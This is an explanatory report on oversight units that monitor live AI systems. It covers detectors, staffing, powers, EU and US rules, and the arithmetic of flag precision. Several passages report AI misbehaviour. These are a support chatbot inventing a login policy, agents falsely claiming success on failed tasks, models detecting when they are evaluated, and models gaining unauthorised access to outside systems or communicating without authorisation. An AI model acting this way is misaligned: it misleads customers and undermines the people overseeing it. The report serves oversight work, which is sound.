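# Oversight Units for Live AI Systems: Finding, Handling and Retraining on Poorly Handled Cases

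## What an oversight unit beside a live AI system does

An oversight unit is a group of people, with their tools and procedures, that works beside an AI system and looks for cases the system has handled badly. Companies now let AI systems answer customers, move money and drive cars without anyone checking each decision first, so a mistake takes effect before anyone sees it. The unit fixes the bad cases, works out why they went wrong and gets the system changed so that the same failure does not return. Any such change is called a correction. The best-known kind is retraining, which alters a model's learned parameters with new data, but editing an instruction or repairing a line of code can be enough.

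The nearest official term is post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system goes into at least partial working operation. It defines "monitoring" as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, such as tracking, evaluation or data collection, and lists who should do it among the open questions. An oversight unit must also act on what it measures, which this definition does not cover.

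### One case round the loop

Claude Code is a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. In the spring of 2026, when users returned to a session they had left idle for more than an hour, the assistant repeated itself, picked odd tools and seemed to have forgotten why it had made its earlier edits. Some users flagged the problem with the program's feedback command or by posting examples online. A flag is any mark that a user, an employee or an automatic check puts on a case to ask for review. An automatic check that flags cases is called a detector.

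Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the engineers' account. At first they could not tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and two unrelated experiments hid the fault when they tried to reproduce it. InfoQ (2026) reported that an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, meanwhile reviewed 6,852 session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. Anthropic has not confirmed all of her claims, though the symptoms match.

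The cause was a small bug in a change Anthropic shipped on 26 March to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. The software was supposed to clear the assistant's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. The engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the bug, and they released a fix on 10 April. They also reran their automated code reviewer on the faulty change. A newer model caught the bug when it could see the related code, and an older one did not, so Anthropic is now giving the reviewer access to related code. The bug had probably used up subscribers' usage limits too fast, and on 23 April the company reset those limits for every subscriber.

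The fix involved no retraining. Ideally, a unit provides a remedy right after the flag, before review, diagnosis, correction, test and release, so that the customer does not wait for the engineers. Here the remedy came thirteen days after the fix, and by then, according to Fortune (2026), several heavy users said they had cancelled. Two other faults from the same weeks needed only a rollback, a return to the earlier setting or version. For later changes that might reduce quality, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts, also called staged release, in which a small share of traffic gets the new version first and the share grows if the results hold.

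### Live systems and poorly handled cases

A live system is an AI system whose outputs take effect within seconds, before a person has checked them, such as a chatbot that issues refunds. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, uses the broader category "production ML system", which also includes models that process records in batches. For example, a model that ranks job applications for a recruiter to read is in production but not live.

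A poorly handled case is a single case in which the system's output or action fell below the organisation's stated standard, whether or not anyone complained. In April 2025 the coding tool Cursor began logging customers out when they switched devices. When one of them wrote to support, a chatbot called "Sam" answered that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy, which did not exist, Fortune reported. A co-founder corrected the record on Reddit after the story had spread among developers, according to eWeek. The case was poorly handled as soon as Sam sent the reply, and a customer who believed it would have had no reason to complain.

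In a hypothetical support service, an AI system settles 100,000 cases a day and handles 1% of them, or 1,000, poorly. In one of these, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. The system replies that the money is on its way and closes the case, but it never places the refund order. A handover, which passes a case to a person before it is settled, might have prevented this error, but nothing indicated that the case needed one.

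### Outages, drift and reportable incidents

Poorly handled cases are a different problem from outages, in which the service stops answering or returns errors and the people who run the servers usually know within minutes. Rao and colleagues distinguish operational monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure keeps up a consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. An oversight unit mostly does functionality monitoring. Companies do mix the two in public. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) is an entry on the company's status page, with the usual progress from "investigating" to "resolved", although the problem was the quality of the answers rather than their delivery.

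Drift is a change over time in a stream of cases, never in a single case. Either the inputs change, or the relation between inputs and right answers does. If the invented service starts selling a new product, customers send questions unlike those the system has handled before. If it shortens its refund window, the questions stay the same but the right answers change. Naveed and colleagues call this second kind concept drift, and only two of their 94 sources monitor it. Most monitors track shifts in inputs or outputs, which doesn't require labels (records of what the right output for each case was). Such a shift gives the unit a reason to investigate, but does not establish that the system has got worse.

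Some cases become incidents that an organisation must report, or that a regulator takes up on its own initiative. The law determines which cases these are, and it varies by industry and country. School-bus cameras in Austin, Texas, caught Waymo's driverless taxis passing stopped buses at least 22 times in one school year, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. Each was a poorly handled case, and Waymo said in January 2026 that none had led to a collision. The school district said in a letter of 20 November 2025, which the federal road-safety regulator later posted, that five of them came after software updates meant to solve the problem, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

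Waymo then filed a safety recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into whether the remedy had worked, as The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The query does not establish that the remedy failed, but Waymo now has to satisfy the regulator that it worked. The company replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

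### Silent failure

The loop is older than AI. Factory inspectors pull items off the line and have the machine reset when too many fail. Card-fraud desks review payments that a model marks as suspicious and use the outcomes to improve the model. Rao and colleagues date the rise of DevOps, which joins software development with operations, to around 2008, with MLOps following for machine learning. They warn that these tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI needs. In the older trades, something outside the unit, such as a gauge, a cardholder's dispute or a crash, tends to expose the bad item sooner or later, but a live AI system can go wrong without any of these signals.

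This is silent failure, in which the system stays up and returns answers that look valid but are wrong. For agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) defines it as a task left incomplete with no exception, error code or spike in response time. *FailureAtlas* (2026) explains that ordinary monitoring misses such failures because it counts a web server's reply as a success if it arrives in good time with the code "200 OK". If a fault drops the customer's last message from the conversation and the model makes up a fluent answer, the server log still shows 100% success. The missing refund at the invented service would also look like a success in the log.

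On tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that agents falsely claimed success in 45–48% of their failures where only the agent could act on the records. The figure was 3% in a telecoms setting where the customer could act too, perhaps because a customer with some control notices sooner that nothing has happened. These rates differ too much to assume that either applies to a live service.

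There is less evidence from running systems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. The faults went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while the automatic indicators showed no problems. In one incident, a bug saved an error page in place of the day's material, and the language model turned it into a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that never happened. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. That figure does not hold for failures in general, because it comes from one small system whose operator also classified the incidents and collected only those with a silent phase.

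Large services have the same problem. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to servers configured for a different use. A routine load-balancing change then made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The affected users still got answers, but poorer ones. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, thirty days after the error began. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), its evaluations missed the decline partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

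### Why testing before launch cannot replace the loop

Rao and colleagues regard testing before launch as valuable but give reasons why it falls short. One is that the same input can produce subtly or even vastly different behaviour on different runs. If a certain kind of refund request goes wrong one time in a hundred, a tester who runs it twenty times has about an 82% chance of seeing no failure (0.99 to the twentieth power). Another is that controlled settings cannot reproduce the range of ways people use a live system. Researchers have also found models that detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once deployed.

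The Claude Code bug fits this account well. It got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own daily use because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. A separate change in the same weeks, an instruction to keep replies short, went through several weeks of internal testing with no sign of a regression (a failure on work that the earlier version handled well). A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop.

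But the same facts also support testing. The broader evaluations found the drop and the newer code reviewer found the bug, so better tests might have stopped both before release. The engineers had no reason to run those tests until users gave them one. The loop therefore complements testing before launch by showing testers where to look next time.

### Recall and precision

A unit needs to know what share of silent failures it catches. Recall is the share of poorly handled cases that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged cases that were poorly handled. Suppose that users and detectors at the invented service flag 2,000 cases in one day, and reviewers find that 600 of them were poorly handled. Recall is 600 out of the day's 1,000 poorly handled cases, or 60%, and precision is 600 out of the 2,000 flagged cases, or 30%. Reviewers spent time on 1,400 cases that were fine, and 400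 customers got a bad result that nobody reviewed.

The unit can calculate precision from the flagged cases, which reviewers have already labelled. Recall is harder to measure because its denominator is all poorly handled cases, including those that were never flagged. In an invented example, that total can simply be given as 1,000, but a real unit has to estimate it by random audit, a review of cases drawn by chance, whether or not they were flagged. Without a random audit, the unit can't tell whether a week with few flags means that the system did well or that the detectors missed poorly handled cases.

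### The six stages

Naveed and colleagues sort monitoring techniques into six stages, and the loop maps onto them fairly well.

| Stage | What it involves | At the invented support service |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Choose measures, baselines and thresholds | Managers write down what a correct refund reply requires |
| Observe | Collect the evidence | The software stores each conversation and any refund order |
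| Detect | Turn evidence into candidate findings | A rule flags replies that promise a refund where no order exists |
| Notify | Tell someone | The flag puts the case in a reviewer's queue |
| Analyse | Establish cause, severity or validity | A reviewer labels the case and an engineer traces the fault |
| Respond | Change the system, or start a change | Engineers block such replies, then repair or retrain |

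The stages match an oversight unit's work least well at the end. Naveed and colleagues found that their sources offer more on detecting problems than on explaining them or linking them to a fix, and only nine of the 78 that present an approach or tool evaluate it in live production. Their "respond" stage lists two techniques, automatic blocking of unacceptable output and automated retraining. They count something as a response only if it changes the system or triggers a change, so an alert alone does not qualify. Paying the customer the missing refund would not qualify either, because it leaves the system unchanged, but an oversight unit still has to put right each case it finds.

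## Who staffs the unit and what it may decide

At the invented support service, the customer whose refund never went through needs one person to pay her and another to change the software that closed her case. The first must have access to the payment system and permission to spend the company's money. An oversight unit brings both kinds of staff together, and its usefulness depends largely on which of them can make decisions without asking for approval.

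### Roles and handoffs

Naveed and colleagues list data scientists, software engineers, operations engineers, domain experts, system owners and managers among the people who have to coordinate on monitoring. Job titles differ between companies, so it is easier to describe staff by the work they do.

Operations staff watch the flags as they come in. When a rule finds a promised refund without a matching order, one of them attaches the conversation and the payment record and passes the case to a domain reviewer who knows the refund policy as well as an experienced support agent does. The reviewer decides whether the reply fell below the company's standard, records a label and arranges payment to the customer. The number of reviewers the unit needs depends on how many cases one person can judge carefully in a day.

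A data scientist receives the labelled cases in batches. She looks for what they have in common, such as two charges to the customer on the same day, and estimates how many similar cases nobody has flagged. She sends her diagnosis to the risk officer and the system owner. The risk officer works out how many customers have lost money, compares the loss with the company's limit, and checks whether the law requires a report. The system owner, the manager who is responsible for the live system and controls its engineers' time, decides what to change. After the release, the engineers tell the reviewers and the data scientist what they changed, so that both can check whether the failure has stopped.

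In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles, and some combinations are worse than others. For example, an engineer who labels failures in her own code has a reason to be lenient.

The process can also fail when nobody has agreed what to do with a finding. Rao and colleagues report that one attendee at the workshops NIST held in spring 2025 found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". This was one anonymous remark from workshops that drew about 200 outside experts, so it does not show how common the problem is. But Rao and colleagues link it to a wider lack of guidance on reporting and response, and other attendees wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction.

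A written plan can specify, for each type of finding, who decides, how quickly, and who takes over if that person does not reply. At the invented service, the plan might require the operations employee on shift to send all refund requests to human staff once reviewers confirm twenty missing orders in an hour, and then to phone the system owner. An employee working at night would then not have to judge whether twenty is enough to justify acting.

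### Where the unit sits

A company can put the unit inside the product team, in a separate risk function or in internal audit. These options follow the three lines model, a common way to divide responsibility for risk in banking. The people who run a product manage its risks from day to day. A risk or compliance function supplies expertise, and monitors and challenges their work. Internal auditors check, on behalf of the board, whether both groups are doing their jobs. The Institute of Internal Auditors shortened the name from "three lines of defence" in 2020, and its version lets a company blend the product and risk roles.

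Reviewers inside the product team work next to the engineers and can see the code, the logs and the release calendar, which helps them diagnose faults. In the Claude Code case, outsiders could describe the symptoms, but only Anthropic's engineers had the code and could find the bug. But the manager who hears about a fault may also have promised a launch date. Attendees at the NIST workshops described a "move fast and break things" mindset even in high-consequence domains. They also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, if a manager's bonus depends on a low rate of poorly handled cases, the easiest way to earn it is to relax the definition of "poorly handled".

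Staff in a separate risk function have their own boss and no launch date to meet, so they can call a fault serious without missing a target. But they depend on the product team for logs and explanations, and they may not understand the system well enough to challenge what they are told.

Internal audit is even further away. Auditors report to the board, which makes them hard to ignore, but they visit only occasionally, and if they ran the loop every day they would be auditing their own work. They can review it from outside, for example by sampling closed cases to check whether the labels were right and the promised corrections happened.

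The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) offers a useful test for any of these arrangements. It recommends "effective challenge", in which objective experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. These experts need to understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. The guidance mentions possible conflicts of interest between the groups that build models and those that validate them, but it does not prescribe a structure. The Federal Reserve holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the organisation is structured.

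By this test, a unit in the product team usually has the expertise but lacks the independence, while a risk function tends to have the opposite problem. This argument rests on incentives and would be hard to test, because companies do not assign units to departments at random. A sensible compromise is to leave daily detection and remedy with the product team, give the risk function its own random audit and the power to stop the system, and have internal audit check both. The product team then cannot hide a decline by flagging fewer cases.

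### What the unit may order

Four powers matter most. The examples are again from the invented service.

| Power | What the unit can do | At the invented support service |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Take it offline or return to an earlier version | Human agents take over every case |
| Narrow its scope | Withdraw a type of case or a permission | The system still answers questions but may not promise refunds |
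| Order a correction | Oblige the system owner to end a failure by a set date | Engineers have five days to tie every promise to a refund order |
| Block a release | Hold back a new version until it passes an agreed test | The next version waits until it handles duplicate charges correctly |

Stopping the system is the most drastic of these powers and can be the hardest to use. If the company has let most of its support staff go, nobody can take over 100,000 cases a day. The unit can only stop the system if the company keeps a fallback, such as an older version or a queue with an accurate waiting time. In some settings an abrupt stop is dangerous, as when a driverless car halts in fast traffic, so the company has to define a safe state in advance.

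Narrowing the scope is usually less disruptive because most of the service keeps running. Naveed and colleagues list it among the corrective actions that monitoring can support, along with fixing data, changing a configuration, rolling back, retraining and modifying code. The Federal Reserve similarly suggests that banks limit a model's use or monitor it more closely when they urgently need it before validation is finished.

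The employee on shift should be able to stop the system or narrow its scope without permission, because both have to happen fast. Only restarting it should need the system owner's agreement. In the invented service, only 30% of flagged cases were in fact poorly handled, so a single flag should never stop the service, but a cluster of confirmed cases might.

Ordering a correction takes longer. The unit specifies which failure has to end and by when, and the engineers choose how. If the unit also chose the design, it would later have to judge its own idea. Blocking a release is likely to cause the most friction, since it delays everything else in the new version, sometimes including a repair the unit asked for. It helps to have written pass criteria and a named executive who can settle a dispute within a day. Makers of AI medical devices can have a regulator approve some future changes in advance.

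### A unit that can only advise

Some units hold none of these powers and only send recommendations to the system owner, who may accept or decline them. One reason for this arrangement is that the owner knows what stopping the system would disrupt and remains clearly answerable for the result. Another is that engineers may be more open with colleagues who cannot shut down their work.

Delay harms customers, though. Suppose missing refund orders account for 50 of the invented service's 1,000 poorly handled cases a day. If the system owner takes two weeks to act on the unit's advice, the fault affects another 700 customers. The unit can pay the ones it finds, but it finds only 60% of poorly handled cases, so if this fault is typical, about 280 of the 700 get nothing. The Austin school district was in a similar position, but from outside the company. It could report that Waymo's cars were still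 passing stopped buses, but only Waymo could change the driving software.

Advice carries more weight when refusing it takes some effort. The company can require the system owner to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, and send every refusal to a senior executive. Banks already have a reason to keep such records, since the Federal Reserve lists tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions as a benefit of good documentation. An advisory unit might even pass the test of effective challenge if its people have enough influence. But that influence often belongs to one respected person, and the unit loses it when she leaves.

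### When a vendor owns the model

Many companies build their live system on a model they buy from a vendor. These companies, usually called deployers, see the failures because they have the customers and the payment records, but only the vendor can retrain the underlying model. A company whose service ran on the affected Claude model in August 2025 might have noticed the poorer answers, but it could not have fixed Anthropic's routing.

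Vendors also lack information. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index which found that developers do not know how people use their model unless a deployer monitors the use and tells them. A company may be unable to send failed cases to the vendor, because activity logs can contain personal data that it may not legally share without consent, and its privacy promises to business customers can also rule this out.

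The deployer can usually use settings to rewrite the system's instructions, change the documents it draws on, remove its permission to issue refunds, block certain replies, hand over more cases to people or switch to another model. Some vendors also offer fine-tuning, which retrains a copy of the model on the deployer's examples. The deployer can fix the missing refund without the vendor's help, because a few lines of code can hold back any promise of a refund until the refund order exists. If the model misreads customers' requests, changing settings may limit the damage without fixing the fault.

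An oversight unit needs a contract that gives it notice before the vendor changes the model, the right to stay on the old version for a while, access to complete logs, and a deadline for the vendor to answer a reported fault. If the model changes without notice, the unit may see a jump in flags and spend days looking for the cause in its own code. One NIST attendee described how hard it was to adapt to rapid vendor releases and to make sure new features could be monitored before anyone switched them on.

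The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may never receive the vendor's code, data or methodology. It still recommends that the bank learn how the model works, compare its outputs with what later happened, and document any customisation. The bank can use that comparison to justify adjusting the model's output, even without access to the model's internals.

### Incentives, cost and hiring

Attendees at the NIST workshops gave several reasons why companies do less monitoring than they could. Nobody pays for monitoring as an extra feature unless customers want it. Makers and deployers face few requirements to consider harm to other people. They get little reward for reporting incidents, and some organisations benefit from withholding information that would help everyone else. One attendee asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when there were so many compliance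 failures. This concern is also a reason not to leave an oversight unit wholly inside the product team.

Cost was another complaint, especially where a person has to be in the loop. At the invented service, 1,400 of the 2,000 cases flagged each day turn out to be fine. A finance director could easily see reading those as a waste of reviewers' time, but the unit has to read them to find the other 600. Attendees also mentioned limited resources for monitoring agents on long tasks, where a reviewer may have to follow many steps to judge one case.

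Attendees also found it difficult to recruit qualified experts and train existing employees. One warned that an organisation without enough AI expertise could end up with blind spots and overconfidence, presumably because it takes some expertise to know what to look for. Another complained that months could pass before a new employee started.

Rao and colleagues collected these views from people with a professional interest in monitoring, who may be inclined to think companies should do more of it. The views are better evidence of what hinders monitoring than of how much an organisation should spend on it.

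### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act will make part of this arrangement compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring, education or access to essential services. A service that only handles refunds would probably not be classed as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the deployer from the provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

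The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider before anyone else.

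Deployers remain free to organise their own staff, so the unit can belong to any department. But a purely advisory unit could hardly meet these duties alone, because someone has to be able to suspend the system. Banks and other financial firms meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale under a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property, to the authorities. The law firm Jones Walker puts the deadlines at two to fifteen days, depending on the severity and type of incident.

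The deployer's duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act, citing delays in technical standards and national supervision arrangements. As published in the EU's Official Journal, it applies the high-risk rules, including Article 26, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws, such as medical devices. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for the provider's monitoring plan.

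The start date for incident reports is less clear. The amendment postpones three sections of Chapter III, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. An unofficial copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*, gives 2 August 2026, but it may not reflect the amendment. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, applies the two later dates to incident reports as well. The bank's reading makes more practical sense because the rules that classify a system as high-risk also start on those dates, and without those rules it is hard to see which systems the reporting duty would cover.

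The high-risk rules apply to systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A large enough correction could therefore bring an older system under them. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

The amended Act also gives some buyers of AI more rights against their suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider needs. A company that becomes the provider itself, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system, can ask the original provider for information on known failure modes and for access to test the system. The original provider can refuse if it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.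 A deployer that only uses the system has neither right and must negotiate for them in its contract.

### US bank guidance

SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter, was the standard American text on overseeing models until 17 April 2026. On that date, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the guidance that recommends effective challenge. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is the matching bulletin for national banks. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

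The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. It covers a bank's statistical fraud model, but not a chatbot that explains to a customer why the bank blocked her payment. The bank has to work out suitable controls for the chatbot from its general risk-management practices.

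## How poorly handled cases are found

An oversight unit can correct only the cases it knows about, and at the hypothetical support service, 400 poorly handled cases a day go unflagged. Units use seven kinds of signal, which differ in how soon they can flag a case and which failures they miss.

| Signal | What it reads | How soon it can raise a flag | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | Logs, payment records, hourly counts | Seconds to hours | Failures nobody wrote a rule for |
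| Model confidence | The probability a model attaches to its output | At once | Confident errors |
| Drift statistics | The mix of inputs or outputs | Hours to days | Single cases, and changes in the right answer |
| Complaints and ratings | What customers report | Minutes to weeks | Failures customers cannot see or do not mind |
| Staff reports | What employees come across | Minutes to weeks | Cases no employee touches |
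| Later outcomes | Repeat contacts, reversed payments, court rulings | Days to years | Cases whose outcome nobody records |
| Language-model judges | The conversation and any records supplied with it | Seconds to a day | Errors that read like good answers |

Which failures a detector finds also depends on which part of the system it monitors. Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps an agent takes, the servers, and the business process that uses the output. Monitoring in their sources concentrates on the model, and no source covers the whole system. A detector that checked only the reply and the servers would miss the case of the missing refund, because the reply reads well and the servers are working normally. The failure shows up in the record of the agent's steps, which contains no call to the payment system.

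### Rules and thresholds

A rule tests each case against a fixed condition. The rule that flags a promised refund without a refund order only compares two records, so it takes little compute and a reviewer can check its flags quickly. It has to run after the payment system has had time to record the order. If recording takes two minutes, a rule that runs after one minute will flag every good refund.

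The rule catches only the failure its author had in mind. It would miss a refund sent to the wrong card, because an order exists. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) distinguishes failures that a known check would have revealed if anyone had installed it from failures that no check on the available records could reveal. Most of the drift, integration and evaluation failures Bajaj collected are of the first kind, which suggests that many units could still gain a lot from simple rules.

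A threshold on a total or an average can miss a new fault. In the invented service, 50 of the 1,000 poorly handled cases a day involve missing refund orders. When that fault first appeared, the overall failure rate would have risen from 0.95% to 1%, which no sensible threshold on the total would pick up, but a count of refund promises without an order would have jumped from zero to 50.

### Model confidence

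Many models attach a probability to each output. A model that sorts messages by topic might give "refund" a probability of 97%. The service can flag any message whose highest probability falls below a chosen level, and it can do this before replying because the probability comes with the output.

The score is most useful if it is calibrated, meaning that the model is right on about 97% of the cases it scores at 97%. Even a perfectly calibrated score can miss many failures. If the invented service's system scored 90,000 cases at 99.5% and the other 10,000 at 94.5%, and both scores were accurate, the lower-scoring group would contain 550 failures and the higher-scoring group 450. Flagging every case in the lower-scoring group would give a recall of 55% and a precision of 5.5%.

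A language model's probabilities are harder to use for finding errors because they apply to the next piece of text. A low probability may mean only that there were several good ways to phrase the sentence. Engineers can instead have the model answer the same question several times and flag the case if the answers disagree in substance. This takes several times as much computation, and it misses any error the model makes every time, such as misstating a refund rule.

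### Drift statistics

A drift statistic compares the recent mix of cases with the mix in a reference period. One common choice, long familiar in credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts cases into groups and computes

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the share of group i in the reference period, aᵢ is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero when the shares have not changed, and it grows as they move apart. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one.

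In an invented December, customers of the support service start asking about late parcels:

| Type of case | Usual share | December share | Contribution to PSI | Poorly handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 50% | 30% | 0.102 | 1.5% |
| Deliveries | 20% | 50% | 0.275 | 0.5% |
| Other | 30% | 20% | 0.041 | 0.5% |

The index comes to 0.42, well into the range for a large change. But the system handles deliveries better than refunds, so if its failure rate on each type stays the same, poorly handled cases fall from 1,000 a day to 800. Drift can therefore be large without making handling worse.

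Cases can also be handled poorly without any change in the index. On an ordinary day, the service handles 1,000 cases poorly while the mix stays the same. Concept drift, a change in the right answers, can also leave the index at zero. Suppose the company shortens its refund window, but the system keeps quoting the old one. If the customers this misleads send 2% of the 50,000 daily refund questions, the error causes 1,000 poorly handled cases a day.

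Drift statistics need careful settings too. With 100,000 cases a day, a change in the refund share from 50% to 50.7% is statistically significant by a standard test, even though it is too small to matter. A reference period of last week is too recent to reveal a slow change, and one from last summer will trigger an alarm every Christmas. Corrections deliberately change the outputs, so the unit needs a new reference after each release. Rao and colleagues report that an attendee at the NIST workshops asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift monitoring, and they list detecting drift among the remaining barriers.

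The main use of a drift alarm is to help reviewers decide where to sample, which in the December example means the delivery questions.

### Complaints and staff reports

Customers notice failures that no engineer thought to write a rule for, and they can describe the harm. But the customers who give feedback are not a representative sample. One NIST attendee expected people to ignore automatic surveys or to answer them only when unhappy. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, people may also stay silent if reporting takes too much effort or they do not know they can report.

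The effect can be large. If 20% of badly served customers at the invented service answer a survey and 1% of the others do, the company receives 200 answers from the badly served and 990 from everyone else. Poorly handled cases then make up 17% of the answers, although they are 1% of all cases. If a company also trains on ratings, the same bias can affect the next model.

Dissatisfaction is also an unreliable sign of bad handling. A customer may complain about a refund that the system correctly refused, and few people complain when they receive a refund they were not owed. Some people do not know that anything has happened to them. In tests in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither of the two organisations the company managed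 to reach had detected the access.

Employees know more about the cases they do see. A support agent who takes a customer's follow-up call can read the earlier conversation and usually knows what the right answer was. The agent's report then has to reach someone who understands its importance. Attendees at the NIST workshops did not know where to report odd model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

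According to a letter from US congressman Casar (2026) to Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams saw its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that nobody escalated the significance of this. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

### Later outcomes

The eventual outcome of a case is often the best evidence of how well the system handled it. For example, the customer may contact the company again within a week, or her bank may reverse the charge. The drawback is that these outcomes take time to appear. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes labels based on such outcomes as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable, and workshop attendees added that some measures of performance need long-term tracking.

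Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable. Bajaj points out that no component had checked the chatbot's claim against the current policy. Such a check would have taken seconds, whereas the tribunal ruled long after the passenger had acted on the advice.

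A system's decisions can also make its mistakes harder to find. A bank can count the fraud among the payments its fraud model approved, but to estimate how many honest payments the model blocked, it has to investigate some of the blocked payments or let a small random share of them through.

### Language models as judges

A second language model, called a judge, can grade the first one's work. It receives the conversation, the company's standard and any relevant records, and returns a verdict. It can grade all 100,000 cases a day and apply standards too imprecise to write as fixed rules, such as whether a reply answered the question.

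The verdict depends on what the judge is given. If it receives only the conversation about the duplicate charge, it sees a polite message confirming a refund and has no reason to fail the case. If it also receives the payment record, it might find the fault. Naveed and colleagues make a similar point about agents, whose final response can hide loops, invalid instructions to a tool, a half-finished task, or an unsafe action that led to a correct answer. When a system looks up documents before answering, the search and the answer need separate grades so that reviewers can tell which one failed.

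There is little published evidence on how reliable judges are in live service. Naveed and colleagues found few tests of any monitoring tool in live production, and they note that the evidence on generative AI comes mostly from vendors' claims and sources outside academic journals. Rao and colleagues, citing earlier research, raise a more basic problem: without a trusted set of right answers, an evaluator often has no reliable way to tell whether an output is correct. Human reviewers face the same problem, but if a judge gets the refund policy wrong, it will apply the same error to every case it reads.

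### Why most flags can be false

The invented service's current flags have a recall of 60% and a precision of 30%. Suppose its engineers consider replacing them with a judge that flags 80% of poorly handled cases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The judge's precision would be only about 14%, because the service has 99 good cases for every bad one. In 100,000 cases, the judge would raise 800 true flags and 4,950 false ones.

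The general formula is

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of cases that are poorly handled, r is recall, and f is the share of good cases the detector wrongly flags. The table shows what happens if failures become ten times rarer and the judge stays the same.

| | 1,000 failures a day | 100 failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 800 | 80 |
| False flags | 4,950 | 4,995 |
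| Precision | 13.9% | 1.6% |
| Flags to read for each failure found | 7 | 63 |
| Failures left unflagged | 200 | 20 |

To get back to a precision of 14%, the engineers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 0.5%. When an oversight unit does its job well, its detectors' precision falls because there are fewer failures left to find.

The judge would find 200 more failures a day than the present flags do, but it would also raise 3,750 more flags, so reviewers would read about 19 more cases for each extra failure found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case does and how much time reviewers have.

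False flags can also make reviewers too quick to dismiss true ones. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and that flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It then froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

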